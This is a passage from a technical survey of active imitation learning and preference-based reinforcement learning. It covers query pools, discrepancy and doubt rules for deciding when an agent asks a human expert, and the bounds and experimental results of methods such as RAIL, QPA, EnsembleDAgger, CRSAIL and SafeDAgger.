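RAIL: T · O(log(T³/r)).

With T = 1,000 and r = 1, the totals are a billion answers for passive imitation and about 30,000 for RAIL. Both figures leave out constants and describe worst cases, so they aren't forecasts (DAgger learned the kart track from about 15,000 answers). The 2012 paper prints the passive total as T · O(log(T²/r)), which would mean passive imitation needs slightly fewer answers than RAIL. This must be a slip, since it doesn't follow from the rates the paper gives. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014), the longer journal version, prints T³/r.

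On problems where active learning gains nothing over passive learning, RAIL needs on the order of T⁴/r answers, T times as many as passive imitation. Judah and colleagues leave open whether some algorithm could match RAIL's best case and never do worse than passive imitation. They do have a method with that property for a less practical kind of policy. It trains a separate policy for each time step, using the earlier ones to reach that step, and its regret is at most εT². But a thousand-step lap would need a thousand policies, and the agent would have no policy to follow if the lap took longer.

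The guarantee also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the best available policy still errs on one state in a thousand, RAIL's bound multiplies that error by T³ too. For a 1,000-step lap, the bound then allows a loss of a million points on a run worth at most a thousand, so it is uninformative. The passive bound is also uninformative in this case, because it allows a loss of a thousand points.

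More recent theory is more favorable to passive imitation. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) builds on an analysis in which passive imitation's regret after N demonstrated runs is on the order of R · log B / N, where R is the highest possible return and B is the number of policies the learner can choose from. This formula no longer includes the length of the run. The same analysis found that interactive methods can't improve on this in general if the expert's labeling is counted in whole runs.

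Li and Zhang count single answers instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state from the run at random, asks the expert about it and updates the policy. After N answers, its regret is at most on the order of μT · log B / N, where μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause, like u in DAgger's bound. In passive imitation, N labels cover only N/T runs, so the bound is RT · log B / N. STAGGER's guarantee is therefore better by a factor of R/μ, which is large when mistakes are easy to recover from. The advantage disappears if answering a question takes the expert R/μ times as much effort as demonstrating one step.

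STAGGER was tested on four simulated robots in runs of 1,000 steps. On several of them it matched or beat passive imitation with half as many labels, although it gained less on the easier ones. STAGGER doesn't rank its questions, so some of the benefit attributed to clever questions may come from asking about the states the current policy visits.

### One question per pool

The version of RAIL in the proof would be wasteful in practice. It discards its labels after every round, and it spends as many questions on the first pool, which may consist of crashes, as on the last. For their experiments, Judah and colleagues used a variant called RAIL-DW that keeps all its labels and builds a new pool for every question:

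1. Draw five bootstrap samples from the labels so far (random samples of the same size, with repeats) and train a policy on each.
2. Run each of the five policies once in the simulator and put all the states they visit into the pool.
3. Pick the state with the highest density-weighted vote entropy.
4. Ask the expert about it, add the answer to the labels and start again.

Using five policies improves the early pools. A half-trained policy is most reliable near the start of a run, and its errors compound from there, so the five runs overlap at first and scatter later. States near the start therefore get a higher density than states far down a wrong path, which roughly matches how relevant they are to copying the expert.

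The journal version, which calls the algorithm RAIL-DA, tests how many questions to ask per pool. The task was to balance a moving bicycle for 1,000 steps, with five possible actions. With 100 questions per pool, the first 100 questions all came from policies that fell over almost at once, and the agent got worse as it learned from them. With one question per pool, it reached the expert's level after just over 50 questions. Keeping the old labels helped at every pool size on this task.

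The pool is out of date by the second question, whereas the usual advice on batches addresses a different problem, that the questions in a batch resemble one another. Refreshing the pool before every question takes little compute if the simulator does. On a real track, five half-trained policies would have to drive the kart before each question, and most of them would crash.

### Pools full of fallen bicycles

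Judah and colleagues compared their algorithm with passive imitation and with two methods that drew states uniformly from the whole state space. One queried random states, and the other queried the states on which a committee disagreed most. The experts were programs, and the learned policies were simple linear classifiers.

On the cart-pole task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In this version, each run lasts 5,000 steps, even if the pole falls flat or the cart leaves the track. RAIL-DW performed perfectly after 30 to 35 questions, whereas passive imitation needed about 100 to get close. The expert's choice between left and right depends almost entirely on which way the pole is rotating. RAIL-DW needed fewer questions because, as a plot of them shows, it asked mostly about states close to the boundary between the two choices. Passive imitation asked about whatever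 state came next in the run, often far from that boundary.

Both uniform methods did badly on this task and worse on the bicycle, where Judah and colleagues found that almost all of the methods' questions were about a bicycle that had fallen or was certain to fall. No action helps in such a state, so the answer is useless. A committee doesn't solve this, because nothing makes its members agree about a falling bicycle. Pure disagreement also did poorly inside RAIL's pools, which contain many crashes early on, and it needed the density weighting to avoid them.

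The result was different on a highway task, where the agent steers a car through five lanes of traffic by moving left, moving right or staying in lane. The uniform committee method did about as well as RAIL-DA, and even uniformly random questions beat passive imitation. The right action matters in almost any arrangement of cars on a highway, so few questions are wasted on useless states. To judge whether a crude pool is good enough, a designer could start by estimating what fraction of states the agent can't recover from.

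Ranking the states mattered as well as the pool. The program learned more slowly on all four control tasks, including a battle in a strategy game, when it picked states at random from RAIL-DA's pools instead of ranking them. This is stronger evidence for ranking than the small margins in the last section, perhaps because these pools contained so many worthless states.

A person would probably lose patience with questions about fallen bicycles. Judah and colleagues suggest letting the expert reject a question as bad instead of naming an action. The rejection would be informative because it marks a state the agent should avoid. In earlier work, they had used such answers to choose later questions, but not yet to train the policy.

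### A threshold instead of a pool

Confidence-based autonomy, another method in these comparisons, has no pool. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), the agent acts until its confidence falls below a threshold or it reaches a state too far from any it has seen. It stops, asks the teacher for the right action, takes it and carries on. The confidence threshold starts at infinity, so the teacher makes every decision at first. Later the program sets the threshold from the data.

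On the cart-pole task, this agent learned about as fast as RAIL-DW but then stopped improving, because it became confident too early and stopped asking questions. The same thing happened in several trials of a task where the agent marks which letters of a word carry stress. On the bicycle task, it learned only slightly faster than passive imitation, though it ended up near the expert's level. In the strategy game, it did about as well as RAIL-DA. Judah and colleagues tried fixed thresholds and other ways of adjusting them, and found none that worked on every task.

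The comparison was somewhat unfair to confidence-based autonomy. Chernova and Veloso had tested it only on driving, with a large set of initial labels. Judah and colleagues gave every method only the minimum number of labels its classifier needed to run, and they report that confidence-based autonomy improved on all their tasks when it started with more. Still, an agent that uses a confidence threshold will stop asking too early if it is overconfident. Ranking avoids this problem because a pool always has a top-ranked state, so the agent keeps asking until its budget runs out.

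### Exploring first and asking afterwards

If the human answers questions about reward rather than actions, there may be no expert who can do the task, and therefore no expert state distribution to sample from. The agent can instead explore widely before anyone tells it the task, store everything it sees, and later ask the human about a small part of it.

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) proves how few questions this can take. In the exploration phase, the agent receives no external reward. Instead, it gives itself a bonus for each state–action pair that shrinks with repeated visits, so it seeks out pairs it has rarely visited. In the second phase, the agent picks pairs from the stored runs, and a person says whether each action was good or bad. The agent then works out a policy from the stored runs and the learned reward,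 without acting again.

The selection rule works with a set of candidate models of the person. Each candidate f gives the probability f(z) that the person will call the state–action pair z good. The score of a pair is

b(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)|,

where the maximum is over all candidates f and f′ that nearly agree on the pairs already picked. A high score means that two models could be indistinguishable on everything the agent plans to ask and still make very different predictions about z. The agent picks the pair with the highest score, treats it as known, and computes the scores again. Since no step of this uses an answer, the person can receive all the questions in one batch.

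The number of questions is at most on the order of

H · dim² / Δ²,

leaving out logarithms. H is the number of steps in a run, because the agent learns a separate reward function for each step. The term dim measures how complex the set of candidate models is; for linear models it grows with the number of features. Δ describes how reliable the person is. Kong and Yang assume that for every pair, the probability of the answer "good" differs from one half by more than Δ. If the person is right at least 80% of the time about everything, Δ is 0.3.

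This bound doesn't depend on how accurate the final policy is. Ordinarily, getting twice as close to the best policy takes about four times as many reward labels. Here the true reward is either 0 or 1, and the agent only has to find out whether each probability is above or below one half. Once its estimates are all within Δ of the truth, rounding them gives exactly the right reward for every pair in the pool. After that, improving the policy takes more exploration but no more questions.

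The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption about Δ, which rules out borderline cases, such as a racing line that a person would call good about half the time. Kong and Yang also analyse a weaker assumption that allows borderline cases as long as they are rare. The bound then depends strongly on the required accuracy. In the mildest version they consider, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of questions by 16. Even without borderline cases, the bound grows quickly as the person becomes less reliable. Reducing Δ from 0.3 to 0.05 multiplies it by 36.

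Their simulation was tiny, with 20 states, two steps per run and five features. With Δ at 0.05, the agent came within 0.02 of the best possible return after about 70 questions, while an agent that drew questions at random from the same pool needed about 200. To get within 0.01, the selective agent needed about 150 questions, compared with some 2,000 steps of exploration. The formula for the bound gives 20,000 questions for these values, although the problem contains at most 260 different state–action pairs. The formula is useful for showing what the number of questions depends on, but its estimate is much too high.

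A pool like this can serve many tasks. If a robot's owner wants it to do a new task, the person answers new questions about the old runs, and the robot doesn't have to explore again. But the exploration has to reach every part of the environment that any task might involve. In the simplest case, the number of runs grows with the number of states, and a physical robot would have to visit dangerous states too.

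The method also works with runs that somebody else collected, but the policy's quality then depends on how well those runs cover the states a good policy would visit. *OPRIDE* (2026) is a method for learning from preferences with a fixed set of stored runs. According to the paper, questions chosen to improve the reward model may be wasted on refining it in regions that the best policy never enters. *OPRIDE* therefore picks the questions that reveal most about which policy is best, and leaves the reward model imprecise elsewhere.

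### When the pool goes stale

Most agents that learn from preferences train continuously and draw their questions from the replay buffer. After an agent has practiced driving a kart for an hour, much of its buffer still shows its early attempts, when it bumped along the wall. The reward model may well be uncertain about those clips, but the agent no longer drives like that.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why elaborate rules for choosing clips often do little better than random choice. They first saw this in a small navigation task, where an agent crosses a flat square to reach a goal and can ask only eight questions. Most of the clips came from places that the agent's current policy no longer visited, whether it picked them at random or by the disagreement of a committee.

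Their remedy is to shrink the pool. PEBBLE, the standard method they started from, draws its clips from the last 100 runs. Their method, QPA, usually keeps only the last 10 and picks clips from these at random, with no committee or acquisition score. QPA also takes half of the agent's training experience from these recent runs, so that the agent practises where the reward model is most accurate. Finally, it cuts each pair of clips the human has compared into 20 pairs of shorter clips, which all keep the human's answer.

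Hu and colleagues support the idea with a short calculation. Suppose the learned reward is off by at most ε on average over the states the current policy visits, and the agent's estimate of its values adds an error of at most α. The estimated value of the policy is then off by at most

ε/(1 − γ) + α,

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 100ε + α. Errors in the reward for places the policy never goes don't enter into it. But this only covers how well the agent can judge the policy it already has. Whether some quite different policy would be better is another matter, and clips of recent behaviour can't tell it much about that.

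The table gives some of their results, averaged over five runs. SURF is a version of PEBBLE that also guesses answers for pairs of clips that haven't been compared. The last column is for an agent that receives the true reward. A program that knew the true reward compared the clips, so the answers contained no human error.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
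| Two-legged walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, open a drawer (% success) | 3,000 | 58 | 47 | 65 | 92 |
| Robot arm, open a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference methods on every task and at every number of queries in Hu and colleagues' tables, but individual results are much less certain. On the drawer task, the standard deviation was more than 40 percentage points for all three methods, so a gap of 7 points is weak evidence of a difference. On the walker task, the standard deviations were between 130 and 170 points, well below the gap of more than 400 points between QPA and PEBBLE.

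The table shows the combined effect of all three changes. In a separate test on the walker and the cheetah, Hu and colleagues changed only PEBBLE's pool. The clips then matched the current policy's behavior much more closely, and the agent's return rose considerably. On some tasks, though, the full gain depended on combining recent clips with recent training data.

They also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer, in case old runs contained something valuable that the agent had since abandoned, but this made the results worse. The agent still explored in these experiments because its learning algorithm rewards it for varying its actions, but it didn't use human answers on old behaviour.

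A pool can also be too small, since two clips from the last few runs are likely to look alike. Hu and colleagues kept the last 30 or 60 runs for the three robot-arm tasks, but a pool of 50 brought no improvement on the four-legged robot's running task. The right size evidently depends on the task, and perhaps on how fast the policy is changing.

Another weakness appeared on the four-legged robot's tasks, where QPA at first learned faster than the agent trained on the true reward but stalled once it had used up its queries. A reward model that is accurate only around the current policy probably needs new answers as the policy changes. Kong and Yang's pool avoids this problem by covering the whole environment from the start, which is feasible only in environments small enough to explore thoroughly.

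Later methods change what goes into the pool or which clips the agent may pair up. *SENIOR* (2025) gives the agent extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states similar to what the human has preferred, so that its recent runs contain more clips worth asking about. *STAIR* (2025) tries to avoid pairing clips from different stages of a task. If one clip shows a robot reaching for a door handle and the other shows it pulling the door open, a preference between them gives little information about how to do either. The program estimates how far apart the clips are in time, using the number of steps between their starting states and between their final states, and discards pairs that are too far apart.

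With a reasonable pool, how the pairs in it are ranked may matter less than how long the clips are. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several people with conflicting preferences, compared uniformly random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a candidate pool ten times as large. It reports only a modest gain from the uncertain pairs. With the number of questions fixed, the amount of behaviour shown in each question made much more difference.

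## What is discrepancy, and which states does it pick out?

Researchers use the word "discrepancy" for two different measurements. One is how far the agent's steering is from what the human would have done in the same state. The other is how far the unlabelled states are from those the human has already labelled. The agent can compare states by itself, but it needs the human's answer to compare actions.

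### The difference between two actions

If π(s) is the agent's action in state s and π*(s) is the human's, the action discrepancy is

δ(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖².

A rule based on discrepancy sets a threshold τ and queries the human, or hands them the controls, wherever δ(s) is larger than τ. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used τ = 0.0025 for a simulated racing car whose steering runs from −1 to 1. If the agent would steer 0.10 and the human 0.16, the discrepancy is 0.06² = 0.0036, which triggers the rule. If the human would steer 0.13 instead, it is only 0.03² = 0.0009, which doesn't. The rule triggers when the two differ by more than 0.05, or 2.5% of the range from full left to full right. Zhang and Cho chose this value so that roughly a fifth of their initial training examples would exceed it. After plain imitation learning,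 their network was within the threshold on 77.7% of the examples.

The comparison covered only steering angles, although the car could also brake. If the expert steered straight and braked for a stationary car, an agent that steered straight and hit it would have had a discrepancy of zero. The measure also counts the human's own inconsistency against the agent. If a person's steering for the same picture varied with a standard deviation of 0.04, an agent that had learned the person's average perfectly would still exceed the threshold about a fifth of the time.

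The larger problem is that the agent can't use δ(s) to decide whether to ask, because computing δ(s) requires π*(s), which is the answer it would be asking for. On a lap of 1,000 pictures, the human has to supply 1,000 steering angles whether the rule triggers ten times or 900. Used directly, action discrepancy decides who acts but doesn't save any queries. It can still be useful, since it keeps a half-trained agent from driving off the track, and the queries are easy to answer if the expert is a program.

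To make fewer queries, an agent needs a signal it can compute without the human's answer. SafeDAgger and AIM train a second model to predict the discrepancy. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists several other such signals in current use, including disagreement in a committee and estimates of novelty and risk.

### Adding the agent's own doubt

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, compared action discrepancy with doubt, the variance of the actions that a committee of networks proposes. Their aim was to let the agent act as often as possible without causing failures, and they state that they weren't trying to reduce queries. The expert labelled every state the system visited. They tested three rules for when the agent may act:

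- Under the discrepancy rule, the squared difference between the committee's average action and the expert's must be at most τ.
- Under the doubt rule, the variance of the committee's actions must be at most a second threshold, χ.
- Under EnsembleDAgger, both conditions must hold.

Whenever the agent may not act, the expert does.

They object to using discrepancy alone because how dangerous an error is depends on where it happens. On a wide straight, a kart can be off by 0.2 for a moment and nothing happens, but next to a wall 0.05 may be too much. A single τ is therefore too strict in some places and too lax in others. Ideally the tolerance would shrink as the kart approached the wall, but an agent without a model of the track doesn't have the walls' locations.

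Menda and colleagues use high doubt as a rough sign of danger. They assume that experts keep a margin of safety and so rarely visit states close to failure. If that is right, states that don't resemble the expert's are more likely to be dangerous. The committee's members also tend to disagree in such states, so doubt is high there.

### The pendulum

Menda and colleagues first tested the rules on the task of stabilising a pendulum with a motor. The pendulum's state has only two numbers, angle and speed, so they could map where each rule let the agent act. The motor is so weak that from some states even the expert can't bring the pendulum to rest. The committee had ten networks.

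A lenient rule lets the agent act in more of the map than a strict one, regardless of what the rule measures. Before each round, Menda and colleagues therefore searched for values of τ and χ that would let the agent act in equal shares of the map, and they increased that share from round to round.

The states that the doubt rule permitted clustered around those the expert had already labelled. The states that the discrepancy rule permitted were scattered over the map, some of them in dangerous places far from any label, where the agent agreed with the expert by chance. The network still outputs some torque for states unlike those it was trained on, and as the state varies, the expert's torque will sometimes match it. If actions are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.05, a random guess agrees with the expert about one time in twenty. The agent hasn't learned anything about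 such a state, and may choose a completely wrong action in a slightly different one.

Both rules let the agent act in equally large areas, but the discrepancy rule's area included states where the agent and the expert agreed by chance, which left less area around the labelled states. This rule rarely let the agent carry the pendulum away from the expert's path, so the new labels were hardly more informative than an ordinary demonstration. Under the doubt rule, the agent acted until it reached the edge of the familiar region, where the expert took over and labelled states the agent hadn't seen. The agent trained with the doubt rule could bring the pendulum to rest by itself from a much larger set of starting states than the agent trained with the discrepancy rule.

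A second experiment kept the thresholds fixed, as a practitioner would have to. Menda and colleagues ran six rounds 30 times for each of χ = 0.001, τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. Under the doubt rule, the agent acted in far fewer states than under either discrepancy rule, yet it learned faster and never took the pendulum out of the region from which the expert could recover. Both discrepancy rules had failures. The stricter one had fewer, but the agent learned more slowly under it. The doubt rule was safer partly because it let the agent act in so few states at this setting, but that alone wouldn't explain the faster learning.

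### The running robot

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with 18 measurements in its state and six numbers in its action. Chance agreement should be rarer here because six numbers have to match instead of one, although the thresholds were also looser. Menda and colleagues limited the committee to five networks to save computing time. They trained it for seven rounds of one run each and tested five values of each threshold, repeating every setting 100 times. They measured how well the agent ran alone and how well the agent and expert ran together, with the rule switching control between them. They used the joint score as a proxy for safety because HalfCheetah has no clear definition of failure.

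At every trade-off, the doubt rule produced a better agent than the discrepancy rule for the same loss in the joint score. Combining the rules always improved the joint score, as expected, because the agent then has to pass two checks and the expert acts more often. It improved the agent itself at only one of the five combinations tested (τ = 0.5 with χ = 0.05), and only slightly. All five kept τ at ten times χ, so a better combination may exist.

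Discrepancy limits how far the agent's action can be from the expert's. The doubt rule alone allows any action the committee agrees on in a familiar state, and if all the networks have learned the same mistake, only a comparison with the expert will reveal it. Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) had this problem in *DADAgger*, where they trained a simulated racing car by asking only about the states with the most disagreement. Their agent was sometimes confidently wrong, so it didn't ask and repeated the same failure. In one experiment that began with no labels, 30 of 50 rounds ended in similar failures.

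The combined rule doesn't seem to save queries, although Menda and colleagues remark that it could, because the expert only has to be consulted when doubt is low enough for a comparison to matter. When doubt is high, the expert has to act, which also means supplying the answer. To save queries, an agent would have to use the doubt rule alone and stop consulting the human whenever doubt is low, but it would then lose the protection against shared mistakes.

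### When unfamiliar doesn't mean risky

The doubt rule assumes that experts stay away from danger, and Menda and colleagues point out that this assumption fails at what they call bottlenecks. Suppose the kart track includes a narrow bridge. The expert crosses it on every lap, so it is very familiar and doubt there is low, but a small steering error sends the kart over the side. The agent can also hand over control unnecessarily, for example on a wide grass verge that is harmless but unfamiliar because the expert never drives there.

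Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert mostly has one right action per state. Committees for continuous steering usually compare single proposed actions, not probabilities. At the stone pillar, if half the members propose −0.5 and half propose 0.5, the variance is large no matter how much data they have seen. Discrepancy also fails here. If the agent goes left and the human would have gone right, δ(s) is 1, 400 times Zhang and Cho's threshold, although both actions are fine.

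Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Diff-DAgger* with a program that learns to walk around a circle, either clockwise or counter-clockwise. The committee's variance was high where the paths divide, even though the training data covered that point well. Their solution uses a diffusion policy, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an action is left. To train such a policy, a program adds noise to the expert's actions and penalises errors in predicting that noise. Their robot computes the same penalty for the action it is about to take. Both ways around the circle appear in the training data, so both get a low penalty. The robot calls the expert when the penalty stays above a high percentile of its training values for several steps in a row.

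They tested how well this signal predicts failure in simulations of stacking cubes, pushing a block and plugging in a charger. In the pushing task, one expert preferred turning the block clockwise and another counter-clockwise. The diffusion penalty scored 42.7% higher than the variance across five policies on F1, a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Lee and colleagues call the comparison method Ensemble-DAgger, but their version uses only doubt and leaves out the discrepancy check.

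### How much the choice of signal matters

*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) compared these signals with an equal budget of 20 demonstrations on five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of input (exact state or camera image). Averaged over the ten settings, the success rate was 86.5% for SafeDAgger, which predicts the discrepancy, 88.3% for DropoutDAgger, which measures doubt, and 88.5% for EnsembleDAgger, which uses both. Most of SafeDAgger's deficit comes from wiping a table with camera input, where it reached 69.6% and the other two reached 83.2% and 84.4%. Without that setting, the three averages are within 0.7 percentage points of each other.

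Lee and colleagues' diffusion penalty beat all three methods in six of the eight robot settings and tied for the best in the other two. With exact-state input, its largest lead over EnsembleDAgger was on a block-pushing task (94.1% against 85.9%). The expert in that task always turned the block the same way, so a choice between equally good actions probably doesn't explain the lead.

Khanal and colleagues' method keeps the diffusion penalty on the robot tasks but changes what the expert demonstrates. It groups the agent's recent failures by the position of the robot and the object, picks a group that is both common and severe, and requests a demonstration that starts near the point where those failures began. It had the highest average in all ten settings, with one tie, and led the strongest alternative by 2.8 points on average. With only ten demonstrations, which they tested in three settings,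 the lead was 9.1 points. When very few demonstrations are available, which failure the expert corrects may matter more than which signal is used to detect it. A person served as the expert only on the simplest task, a small grid, while programs filled that role on the rest.

### Using both kinds of discrepancy

An agent can avoid the circularity by using the difference between states to decide whether to ask, and the difference between actions to decide what to do with the answer. Kim and Pineau (2013), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, proposed such a method several years before EnsembleDAgger. They measure the distance between a state s and a labelled set D of n states as

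MMD(s, D) = √[k(s, s) − (2/n) · Σ k(s, s′) + (1/n²) · Σ Σ k(s′, s″)],

where the sums run over the states in D. The function k measures similarity and is 1 for identical states and close to 0 for very different ones. The middle term reduces the distance when s resembles the labelled states. The last term allows for how much those states resemble each other.

The agent trains a separate policy on each round's data. At every step, it works like this:

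1. Find the labelled set closest to the current state, and use the policy trained on it.
2. If the distance is at most α, act without asking.
3. Otherwise, ask the human for the right action.
4. If that action differs from the agent's by more than γ, carry out the human's action and store it as a new example. If not, carry out the agent's action and discard the answer.

Only α affects the number of queries. The threshold γ applies after the human has answered, and discarding the answers that agree seems wasteful, since keeping them would require no extra work.

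In a simulation of bringing a car to a target speed with the pedals, Kim and Pineau's agent did much better with about 200 expert actions than DAgger, which needed at least 800 to come close. This may be partly because their agent had several policies instead of one. They also trained a robotic wheelchair to drive around obstacles, and it could drive by itself after three rounds, compared with seven for DAgger. But to protect pedestrians in the later tests, they set α to zero for the wheelchair, so a person had to supply an action at every step. The wheelchair results therefore show the benefit of letting the human take over, not of asking fewer questions. Taking over also improved the person's answers, because they found it hard to judge how sharply to turn when the robot ignored their commands, as it does in DAgger.

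### Comparing gradients instead of states

Distance between states ignores what the model has learned about them. Khosravani and Zilles (2026), in *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning*, instead compare how labelled and unlabelled examples would change the model. Their score uses the gradient of the training loss, a list of numbers that says how each of the model's parameters should change to fit an example better. Computing it requires a label, and they use the model's own guess, which they call a pseudo-label. Each round has six steps:

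1. Train a classifier on the labelled set.
2. Give every example x in the pool a pseudo-label, ŷ, the class that the classifier considers most likely.
3. Compute the gradient g(x) of the loss on x with the label ŷ, usually for the last layer only.
4. Compute the average gradient ḡ over the labelled set.
5. Score x by how far its gradient is from the average of the labelled set with x included.
6. Ask the human about the b examples with the highest scores, add the answers and start again.

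With n labelled examples, the average including x is (n·ḡ + g(x)) / (n + 1), so the score is

score(x) = (n / (n + 1)) · ‖ḡ − g(x)‖.

The factor in front is the same for every candidate, and the program can ignore it when ranking them.

Once training has nearly converged, ḡ is close to zero, because the labelled examples no longer push the model in any common direction. The score is then roughly the length of g(x). For a two-class classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, that length is √2 · (1 − p(ŷ|x)) times the size of the last layer's input. If two inputs have equal size, one whose predicted class has probability 0.5 scores 50 times as high as one whose predicted class has probability 0.99. The method is therefore close to uncertainty sampling, and it shares the weakness of EnsembleDAgger's doubt rule. If the model gives a wrong class probability 0.99, the score is low, even though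 the true label would produce a gradient 99 times as long as the pseudo-label does, because the score is computed before the human answers.

The idea comes from a theorem that bounds how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. One term in the bound grows with the difference between the gradients computed on the full training set and on a random part of it. Khosravani and Zilles treat the theorem as inspiration and don't claim that their rule reduces the bound.

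They tested the score on eight datasets, including newsgroup posts, spoken letters, traffic signs and several collections of photographs, with batches of 100 to 1,000 labels. For each round, they checked which methods beat which by a statistically significant margin over five runs. Gradient discrepancy and BADGE were beaten least often, Core-Set came in between, and entropy and random choice were beaten most. BADGE was particularly strong in the early rounds and gradient discrepancy in the late ones. The margins were often small, and on one standard set of photographs the methods' accuracies stayed close for most of the labelling. Even so, the results are more encouraging than those of Hakimi and colleagues on TikTok comments.

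Choosing 500 examples by discrepancy from a pool of 25,000 took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.1 for entropy, 3.1 for BADGE and 3.5 for Core-Set. Discrepancy is faster than BADGE and Core-Set because it doesn't try to make the batch varied, and Khosravani and Zilles acknowledge that a batch may contain near-duplicates as a result.

### What changes when the agent moves the pool

All of those datasets are for supervised classification. If an agent's action is a single number and it trains on squared error, gradient discrepancy gives every state the same score. The pseudo-label is the agent's own prediction, so the error is zero and so is every g(x). The kart's steering would have to be divided into classes such as left, straight and right before the method could rank states.

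The score also tends to be high for examples unlike any the model has trained on. When Khosravani and Zilles trained a classifier on photographs of animals and vehicles, pictures of house numbers got higher scores than new photographs of the original kind. In an agent's pool, the strangest states may well be crashes, like Judah and colleagues' fallen bicycles. Each time the agent retrains, it visits different states, while the labelled set still contains those its earlier policies visited, so a large discrepancy may reflect only this change in the states visited.

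Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, tested a simpler discrepancy between states on agents that do change their pool of states. After each run, their method, CRSAIL, asks about every visited state whose distance to its fifth-nearest labelled state is more than R. To set R, the agent first runs its initial policy and measures these distances, then chooses R so that a chosen share α of them exceed it.

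For a fixed policy and a fixed labelled set, α would be the expected share of states the agent asks about if old and new states were exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change the probabilities. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's states aren't exchangeable. Consecutive states resemble each other, and the policy changes every round. In practice, with α at 0.93, the agent asked about only 3.4% as many states as DAgger on one task and 28.3% on another, because it soon spent most of its time near labelled states.

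Firouzkouhi and colleagues set R once and keep it, because they found that updating it as the policy changes largely stopped the number of queries from falling. If the agent keeps resetting R so that 93% of its current distances exceed it, it will keep querying 93% of its states, however well the labels cover them. Rules that always take the top b examples, including gradient discrepancy, have a similar problem because they ask b questions in every round whether or not the agent still needs the answers.

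The table gives total queries as a percentage of DAgger's, averaged over 25 runs with trained programs as the experts. ThriftyDAgger combines committee disagreement with an estimate of risk.

| Task | CRSAIL | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a double pendulum | 3.4 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Push an object with an arm | 28.3 | 54.2 | 64.5 |
| Hop on one leg | 36.7 | 86.2 | 27.6 |

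On average, every method's best policy came within 3% of the expert's score or exceeded it. CRSAIL asked the fewest questions on the first two tasks, but ThriftyDAgger asked fewer on the hopping task. The hopping expert usually fell over after a few hops, so the labelled set contained many states from failing runs. When the agent is about to fall, its state can be close to those states, and CRSAIL then treats it as familiar and doesn't ask.

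## How can a learned estimator replace the pool?

CRSAIL asks its questions after a run has ended, which is too late to help a kart that is about to leave the track. Questions about what to do next time can wait, but not always for long. *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Saran, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a headset that learns to recognise the objects its wearer handles. The headset can ask what an object is called while the wearer is using it, but a question about something from much earlier would be a nuisance. A robot usually can't return to an earlier state, such as the moment before it dropped a cup, although a simulator can restore a saved one.

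An acting agent therefore needs a score that it can compute from the current state alone, and a threshold above which it asks the human. A learned estimator is a second model that provides this score by predicting how much the agent's action would differ from the human's. It trains on states the human has already labelled, then scores any new state immediately.

### From a ranking to a threshold

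Suppose the agent has stored 1,000 states and wants to ask about the 50 with the highest scores. It can sort them and take the top 50, or it can set a threshold between the 50th and 51st highest scores (the 95th percentile) and ask about every state above it. Both methods select the same states. Unlike a ranking, the threshold also works for states outside the pool, so in the next run the agent can compare each new state's score with it as the state arrives.

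If the scores keep the same distribution, about 5% of new states will exceed the threshold, or about 50 of the next 1,000. If the states were independent, the number would usually lie between 36 and 64, but in practice it varies more because neighbouring states have similar scores.

The distribution of scores rarely stays the same while the agent is learning. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve. If training lowers every score by one standard deviation, only about 4 of the next 1,000 states exceed the old threshold. If the kart moves to a harder track and every score rises by one standard deviation, about 260 exceed it. A pool-based agent would ask 50 questions in both cases.

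This can be an advantage, since an agent that needs less help should ask less. But scores also fall when an agent becomes overconfident, which is why confidence-based autonomy stopped asking too early on the cart-pole task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that thresholds like these control how often a robot asks, so the method depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind them.

### SafeDAgger

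Zhang and Cho built such an estimator for their simulated racing car. In their algorithm, SafeDAgger, one network drives and a second predicts whether the first network's steering will stay within the tolerance from the last section, a squared difference of at most 0.0025 from a reference driver's steering.

The estimator's labels come from states in which the program has recorded the reference driver's action. For each of these, the driving network proposes a steering angle. The label y(s) is 1 if the two angles are within the tolerance ("safe") and 0 if they aren't. If p(s) is the estimator's probability that the state is safe, training minimises the average of

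−[y(s) · log p(s) + (1 − y(s)) · log(1 − p(s))].

This is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and it penalises confident mistakes most. For an unsafe state, the loss is 0.11 when p = 0.1 and 2.30 when p = 0.9.

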